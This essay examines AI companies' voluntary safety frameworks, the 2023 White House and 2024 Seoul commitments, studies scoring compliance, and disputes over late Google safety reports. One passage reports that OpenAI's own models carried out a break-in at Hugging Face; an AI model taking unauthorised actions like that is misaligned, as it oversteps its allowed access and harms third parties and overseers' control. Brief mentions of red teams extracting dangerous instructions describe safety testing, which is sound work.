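# Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks as Evidence in the Debate over Industry Self-Regulation

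## What company safety frameworks are and what they are cited to prove

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will detect and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are rare but very large, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The titles vary (OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy), but the documents share most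 of their structure.

Some important developers have no published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, lists none for the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and it urges the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

No law required the first companies to write these frameworks, which is why people argue about what they prove. Opponents of new regulation cite them as evidence that the industry can police itself, while campaigners cite their loose wording and dropped promises as evidence that it can't. Legislators have also borrowed from them. A fact that supports one of these arguments may not support another.

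### The parts of a framework

A framework usually starts from a list of risk categories. The most common are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation, while Cohere concentrates on more everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

For each category, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger specified action. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Most companies describe their thresholds in words like these. xAI prefers numbers, and one of its conditions for release is that a model answers fewer than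 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. A number is easier to check, but it may be a poor measure of the real danger.

A framework then describes the tests that show how close a model is to a threshold, and the safeguards the company will apply if the model reaches it. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and vetting customers, keep users from getting dangerous help. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a private copy and train the refusals away. Many companies add a pause commitment, a promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

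The thresholds matter, but so does who makes the final decision, and that varies by company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Companies also promise some disclosure, commonly through a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A few also promise a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines whether the company followed its own rules. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 provided for such an audit about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures.

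Finally, all twelve companies' frameworks allow for revisions. Some also include a competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones.

### From test result to release decision

The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model reaches threshold X, we will first put safeguard Y in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It appeals partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on it, since it requires little beyond testing until one does.

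The developer of an imaginary model called Heron has promised not to release any model that can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon until safeguards reliably prevent such help. Late in training, the developer gives Heron a written exam on laboratory biology. A poor score would have shown that Heron was below this threshold, since answering questions is much easier than coaching someone through the work. Heron scores as well as specialists, so this quick test can't rule out that it has reached the threshold, but the score doesn't show that it has.

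Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make a real weapon with Heron's help, so the developer gives sixty volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Half may use Heron, and the rest have textbooks and a search engine. Eighteen of the thirty with Heron finish, compared with six of the other thirty. The safety team concludes that Heron has reached the threshold, and the "then" half of the promise takes effect.

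The developer trains Heron to refuse, adds filters and tightens the security around the model's weights. It then hires a red team, a group paid to attack the safeguards, which gets dangerous instructions out of the model within two days. The developer fixes the gap, and a second red team fails after three weeks of trying. The advisory group recommends release through an online service, where the company keeps control of the filters, and advises against publishing the weights. The chief executive agrees, and the system card reports the tests. If the second team had also succeeded, the promise would have required the company to delay the release and would have started to cost it serious money.

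Almost every step in this story involved judgement, including whether eighteen against six is "meaningful" help and whether three weeks of failed attacks is "reliable" prevention. Karnofsky suggested tighter terms, under which a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have a better than one-in-ten chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, observes that companies rarely commit to such figures. Some companies do leave a margin and act when tests suggest that a threshold is near.

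### Between a promise and a law

Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces for itself. The simplest form is a unilateral pledge. Safety frameworks began this way, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own policy "voluntary". Companies can also make pledges to governments, as they did to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They faced no penalty for failing to keep these pledges, but officials knew what they had promised. An industry standards body goes further, since competitors agree on common rules and may inspect or expel one another. AI has only the beginnings of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum, a group through which companies share their practices.

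Under co-regulation, the law requires companies to write the detailed rules and follow them. California's Senate Bill 53 works this way. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), these developers must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Under direct regulation, the state writes the rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals of this kind in California, which include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs.

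These arrangements can be seen as stages in the development of regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built on them. On that view, a framework is a starting point for a law, though those who cite frameworks against regulation treat them as a replacement for one.

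### What the frameworks would have to show

People who cite safety frameworks in favour of self-regulation tend to conflate three claims: that companies will hold themselves to safety rules, that such rules are workable and can be copied into law, and that law is therefore unnecessary.

Showing that companies will bind themselves requires a case in which a model reached a threshold, the company carried out the promised response even though it was expensive, and outsiders could check that it did. Ideally, the case would also give reason to think the company would have acted differently without the promise. Publishing a framework provides none of this evidence, because a company can make an expensive promise years before it has to keep it.

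There is some evidence that developers act on their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied extra safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI went further in August 2026, when early results suggested that its Astra model might be "Critical" for cyberattacks, a finding that the company confirmed on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. It paused about two weeks of training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required a form of monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these measures both to the test results and to a break-in by the company's own models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing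 AI models. A company in that position has strong reasons to slow down even without a framework, which makes the episode weaker evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI.

The workability claim is more modest, and the existence of the documents is evidence for it. A dozen companies, from Microsoft to a start-up such as Magic, have put tests and safeguards in writing, so it is hard to argue that nobody can. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, where they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%. Lawmakers have also drawn on the frameworks, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, name as a foundation for laws in California,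 New York and the European Union.

Drafting a rule is easier than following it, so a published framework doesn't fully show that its rules are workable. For that, companies would have to run the tests and apply the safeguards at a bearable cost, and outsiders would have to be able to tell whether they had. Anthropic has since concluded that meeting some of its earlier commitments on its own would be prohibitively expensive, which suggests that a framework can overstate what is practical.

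The claim that law is unnecessary requires much more, because every company able to build a dangerous model, including the least willing, must make adequate promises and keep them as competition increases. The gaps in the Future of Life Institute's list are already a problem for this claim. Wildeford also argues that voluntary promises work partly because companies expect public anger and government action if they backslide. If he is right, a good record of compliance is evidence that the threat of law works, so it is a poor reason to withdraw that threat.

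Not everyone behind the frameworks believes that law is unnecessary. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI called for binding safety and security requirements.

Critics' claims also need evidence. To show that companies won't bind themselves, critics need a case where a company promised to do something burdensome and then didn't do it. Vague wording in a promise isn't enough. The Future of Life Institute comes closer with its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. It still matters whether a company changed its pledge because it had learned that the rule was bad or merely because it found the rule inconvenient.

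Critics can argue against workability by pointing to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues found attached to major decisions, including pausing development. Such wording would make a poor statute, but that doesn't show that a better one is impossible. The gap between 18% and 54% suggests that companies chose much of the vagueness.

The critics' last claim is that law is needed and that frameworks serve to reduce the demand for binding rules. A failure of self-regulation doesn't by itself show that a law would do better. Wildeford's cautionary example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years. Evidence that frameworks forestall law would be a company or its allies using one to argue against a particular bill, or legislators dropping a bill because of one. A suspicious motive proves little,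 since a framework written to impress can still constrain the company that wrote it.

### Breaking a rule, reading it narrowly and rewriting it

Suppose Heron's second red team had also got past the safeguards, and a rival was a week from launch. The developer could break the rule by releasing Heron anyway, with the promise still on its website. It could read the rule narrowly by deciding that its volunteers knew too much biology to count as "novices", so that Heron had never reached the threshold, or that a preview for ten thousand customers wasn't a "release". Or it could rewrite the rule by publishing a new version of the framework that requires the safeguards only when competitors have them, and launch Heron the next day in full compliance.

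Outsiders can catch a plain breach only if they know the test results and the state of the safeguards, and the company holds most of that information. Narrow readings are harder to judge because they can look exactly like honest decisions about ambiguous evidence. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself acknowledged that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold when doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

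Rewriting is the easiest of these to see, if the company shows its changes. It is common and doesn't violate anything. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic posts marked-up copies of recent revisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company keeps no such record, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

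A clean compliance record can therefore mean very little, since a company that always changes a rule before breaking it will never be in violation. But revising a rule doesn't prove bad faith. Williams and Freund would rather see a company openly drop a promise than leave one in place that it won't follow. It helps to know whether the change came just as the rule was about to constrain the company, and whether something comparably strong replaced it.

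Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that rewrites its framework stays within the law if it publishes and explains the change in time. It is unsettled whether a developer that reads its framework narrowly breaks the law because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

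## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, seven AI companies made joint promises to the US government. The promises mostly covered general good practice, such as testing models, protecting them from theft and telling the public what they can do. None of the promises included capability thresholds.

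In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21, the White House announced commitments from those four companies plus Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In plain words, the companies promised to:

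1. test new models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools, so that people can tell when audio or images come from an AI;
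6. publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short and what it is unsuitable for;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these commitments is hardly about safety, since AI companies already had strong reasons to work on medicine and energy. The July commitments that mentioned particular models also applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

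In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out that the text also didn't explain how test results would affect a release, or how a company would decide whether to publish a model's weights. They found the companies far apart on the second question. A company could therefore run the tests, publish alarming results, release the model and still have kept all eight promises, a gap that if-then commitments are meant to close.

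### A bridge to law or a substitute for it

The White House presented the commitments as an interim measure rather than a replacement for law. The July text called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", then said that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action".

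Most outside experts welcomed the commitments but worried about what would follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) called them valuable but said they had to lead to binding regulation. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies some credit for reasonably detailed statements of intent. But they found no deadlines, no auditing and no consequences for failure, and they warned that it might be a long time before a US law replaced the commitments. Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

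People have cited the same signatures for opposite conclusions. In an email reply published in February by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, Amazon listed its participation among the signs of its responsible practice and said it had kept investing in safety in line with the commitments. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, had told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the many voluntary agreements of the past year, including this one, were positive steps but not enough, and were further evidence that self-regulation won't work. His better argument was about competition. When Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, TikTok took the audience, and Facebook later went back to much the same kind of video, which is a real reason to doubt unilateral restraint. The signatures show only that companies were willing to sign, so they support neither Amazon's conclusion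 nor Harris's.

### Scoring sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and judged all 16 signatories on every one. They used only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, such as system cards, technical reports and blog posts, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

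Two of the researchers scored each indicator independently and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments (76%) about whether a company had shown that it kept its commitments, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

The commitment to reward people who report flaws shows how the scoring works. Companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for disclosing weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. Wang and colleagues made this into two indicators. To meet the first, a company needs a bounty that rewards reports of model vulnerabilities and safety issues, accepts outside participants and covers its flagship model. It must also publish enough detail for the public to judge the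 scheme. Microsoft met this indicator with a new AI bounty. Google didn't, because it had only widened an existing programme, but this met the second indicator, so it scored 50% on the commitment. Salesforce met neither, because it ran a bounty without saying that its AI systems were covered.

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

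The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result supports this explanation, because it signed in July but scored 37%, below the September average. The other six July signers, which made up the entire Frontier Model Forum at the time, had the six highest scores. Signing early seems to have mattered less than being one of the main developers of frontier models.

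The averages for each commitment vary even more, and some of them need explaining.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and got full marks by default; the rest averaged 84% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported tests for severe risks |
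| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 got a point for joining a government-run consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| AI for society's problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
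| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The lower figure gives Palantir zero; the higher one gives it full marks because it isn't a frontier developer |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights by either figure. Excluding Palantir, ten companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had published nothing that met any of the three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two each. Anthropic was the only developer to describe a programme for detecting insider threats.

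### Secrecy, neglect and generous marks

A company may score zero for security because it neglects to protect its model weights or because it guards them closely without saying how. The commitment on weights didn't include a promise to publish anything, and a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger. This is a fair criticism of the companies' silence, but it isn't evidence that their security is weak.

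Some scores are low because the scoring was stricter than the commitment. The commitment on flaws let companies either start a bounty program or widen an existing one, but they had to do both to get full marks. Amazon, Google, Meta and Adobe each met the commitment by doing one, but scored 50%. If either had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

Other marks look too generous. Default passes for companies that don't make audio or images account for 32 of the 256 points the signatories earned in total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

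OpenAI's first place is doubtful too. It received both points for its bug bounty, one of them on the grounds that it had extended the scheme to "model issues". But the bounty terms OpenAI had posted by mid-2024 put the content of a model's answers "strictly out of scope". The scheme paid nothing for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) or for getting the model to explain how to do harm. Without the "model issues" point, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic at 80%, and without both points it would fall to 77%. OpenAI has since added a separate scheme for safety problems, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, but it also excludes jailbreaks.

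It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs, counted the exclusion as a failure in Transformer's review of the first year, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He also conceded that the wording was so loose that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". That is a narrow reading, but outsiders can find little in the text to dispute it.

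Another problem with scoring companies on their own documents is that a hurried test can earn the same point as a careful one, because the documents rarely show how well a company did the work. OpenAI scored 100% for testing, yet the Washington Post had reported in 2024, as Transformer recounted, that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." This could not affect the score because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and assessed a later model, o1. They had a defensible reason for excluding press reports, which was to treat all companies alike and let each control its own score through what it published.

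Even an accurate high score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything. Fortune (2023) described the rules of OpenAI's bounty in April 2023, three months before the company promised the White House that it would have one. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done so anyway, because customers want to know what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum is a more plausible effect, since four of the signers launched it five days after the announcement, but it could equally have been in preparation already. After one year, MIT Technology Review found more testing and watermarking, but according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it wasn't clear what the commitments themselves had changed.

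The scores are therefore poor evidence that companies will constrain themselves. All 30 indicators count equally, so publishing a list of benchmark results counts as much as building a programme to catch insider threats, and the total doesn't reflect how hard each promise was to keep. The average is also weak evidence for critics, because a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

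The study gives much stronger evidence about whether anyone could check companies' compliance than about compliance itself. About 17 months after the first companies signed, a team that reviewed hundreds of documents often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their commitments, and the White House had set up no way to monitor them. Better reporting would have taken little effort. Anthropic already runs a web page that lists what it has done on each commitment, and Wang and colleagues suggest that future agreements require a public report within six months.

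### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody revoked the voluntary commitments. By their own terms, they still applied because Congress had passed no law on the same issues. But the officials who had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities had left, and the text is now in a web archive that is no longer updated.

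This partially answers Ee and O'Brien's question. The commitments were a bridge for a while, since the administration followed them in October 2023 with the executive order, which placed some mandatory requirements on developers. The next president could cancel that order with a signature, but he had no need to repeal the commitments because they had no legal force. The case that they were a blocker is weaker, because although Congress failed to act, it had been slow to regulate technology long before 2023. The White House returned to the same method with a new pact in September 2026.

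## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

The White House commitments committed companies to testing their models but did not specify what they should do after a bad result. Ten months later, on May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that they had secured more specific promises from 16 companies, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

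Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), require a company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The company must also explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models come to them. If a model reaches a threshold and no safeguard can bring the risk back below it, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

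In Paragraph VII, the companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other commitments. They agreed in Paragraph VIII to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics help to assess their models. They also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the White House's eight commitments.

Sixteen companies on three continents thus made a pause commitment, but each chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them, consulting outside testers and its home government "as appropriate". A company can withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosing them would do more harm than good, and it can change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The text sets a deadline for the framework but none for reports on particular models, and it provides for no inspector or penalty.

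### How governments presented the deal

The host governments treated the signatures as an achievement in themselves. In the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the commitments "ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability". South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, was confident that the commitments would become best practice across the industry.

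Six months before the Seoul summit, at Britain's own summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly put this to the British technology department and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, and when mandatory ones would follow. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", though on the day of signing no company had yet had to do anything under them.

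Several of the experts quoted in the government's own press release were more careful. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Both men praised the commitments as a first step towards law, much as Biden had in 2023, whereas the department used them to deflect a question about legislation.

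### Who published a framework

According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework by March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. The ten don't include IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. Of the four companies that joined the commitments later, the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax hadn't published frameworks, but Magic and Nvidia had, which brought the total to twelve.

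The pledge did not prompt all of these documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks well before Seoul, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, 2024, four days before the announcement. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, as Wildeford reported from the city that week. These five companies had gone nine months without publishing a framework, and it is hard to think of a reason for the timing other than the pledge's deadline. This is better evidence of an effect than any from the White House commitments, probably because the Seoul signatories agreed to publish a specific document by a specific date.

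After the deadline passed, it seems to have stopped prompting companies to publish frameworks. In December 2025, METR listed the same twelve companies with published frameworks and the same six signatories without one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026.

A list of published documents also gives little information about their contents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, compared the frameworks with the Seoul text and graded each signatory in a public tracker. The Midas Project (2025) concluded that ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, although Meta and xAI had both published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but its main complaint, that even the better frameworks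 had vague thresholds, is easy to confirm from the documents.

Vague frameworks may still have some legal force. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test for biological risks before release because their frameworks require it, a developer that skips the tests and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This would apply to Mistral or Zhipu as much as to the companies that published frameworks. But it would apply only after someone had been hurt, which is a serious limitation when the potential harms are catastrophic.

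### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks in much more detail. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, with supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each one. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%.

The criteria fall into four groups. The table shows the median score in each group and the score a framework would get if it combined the twelve companies' best practices.

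| Group | What a good framework would contain | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A way to find dangers, including unfamiliar ones, and to model how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, turned into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, with checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
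| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent challenge, audits and openness | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks, one of the weakest areas. The frameworks list familiar dangers such as bioweapons and hacking, but contain almost nothing about how a company would notice a danger that isn't on the list. Safeguards against losing control of a model were also thin. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

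No company scored as high as 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the largest risk it will accept, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, everything else depends on this figure. For example, a company might first decide to accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. It would then work out what test result would indicate that much risk, and how well its safeguards would have to perform to bring the risk back down. Without the first number, nobody can tell whether the test threshold is in the right place. The frameworks mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" rather than numbers. This falls short of the standard in nuclear engineering and also of the Seoul text, in which the signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

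Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation and nuclear power built up their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a chatbot will help cause an epidemic. The field's youth is a good defence of the scores for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%.

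The immaturity of the science is a much weaker defence of the low scores for governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in any detail. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without any scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the gap between the typical company and the best practice is widest in governance.

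The scores measure only what companies have written down. Three disputes over particular models give some idea of how companies treat their promises when they are about to launch a product.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card (Google's name for a system card), and said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the report a week later, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to violate promises the company had made to the US government and at Seoul.

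Google explained that the release was "experimental". TIME later reported that Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had said on April 3 that the company was releasing the model in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a card with the production version. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

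In August more than 60 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The letter accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and of violating paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. It called on the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and disclose which outside bodies test each model and when.

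Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson said in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Google also named three outside testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said the institute had received the model only after its public release.

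Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on which one is at issue. The Seoul text requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google says it made one. The text calls for outside testing only "as appropriate", so giving the institute the model late wasn't a clear breach either, although tests that begin after a release can't inform the decision to release. The text sets no deadline for reports, so it is unclear whether the delay in reporting was a breach. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of the promise to assess models before deployment.

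The accusation about paragraph VIII is stronger. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no outsiders, but it still has to say whether it did. For five months, Google wouldn't tell the public whether the British government had tested its most capable model. Google could reply that the paragraph calls for a general account of its methods, not a statement about each model. The text supports either reading, and nobody has the authority to decide which is correct.

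Other companies were also late. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool for long online investigations, 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1 because, it said, this was "not a frontier model", and the Seoul commitments do cover only frontier models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by late August.

Campaigners drew the opposite lesson from the one the British government had drawn at Seoul. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for real regulation. The Google case supports a narrower conclusion than Miller's. The company appears to have done the tests, which found no dangerous capability, but it acted as if telling the public could wait until after the launch.

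### Deep Think and the borrowed evaluation

A second dispute with Google was over whether an update needed new tests. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends extra computing time reasoning before it answers. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to the mode, which it described as "a major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

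In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked the company whether it had published any for Deep Think. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked further, Google said that it had also done "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

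A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, so the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation. The inference is plausible but unproven. Google's card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so the company's first answer may have been accurate in some sense.

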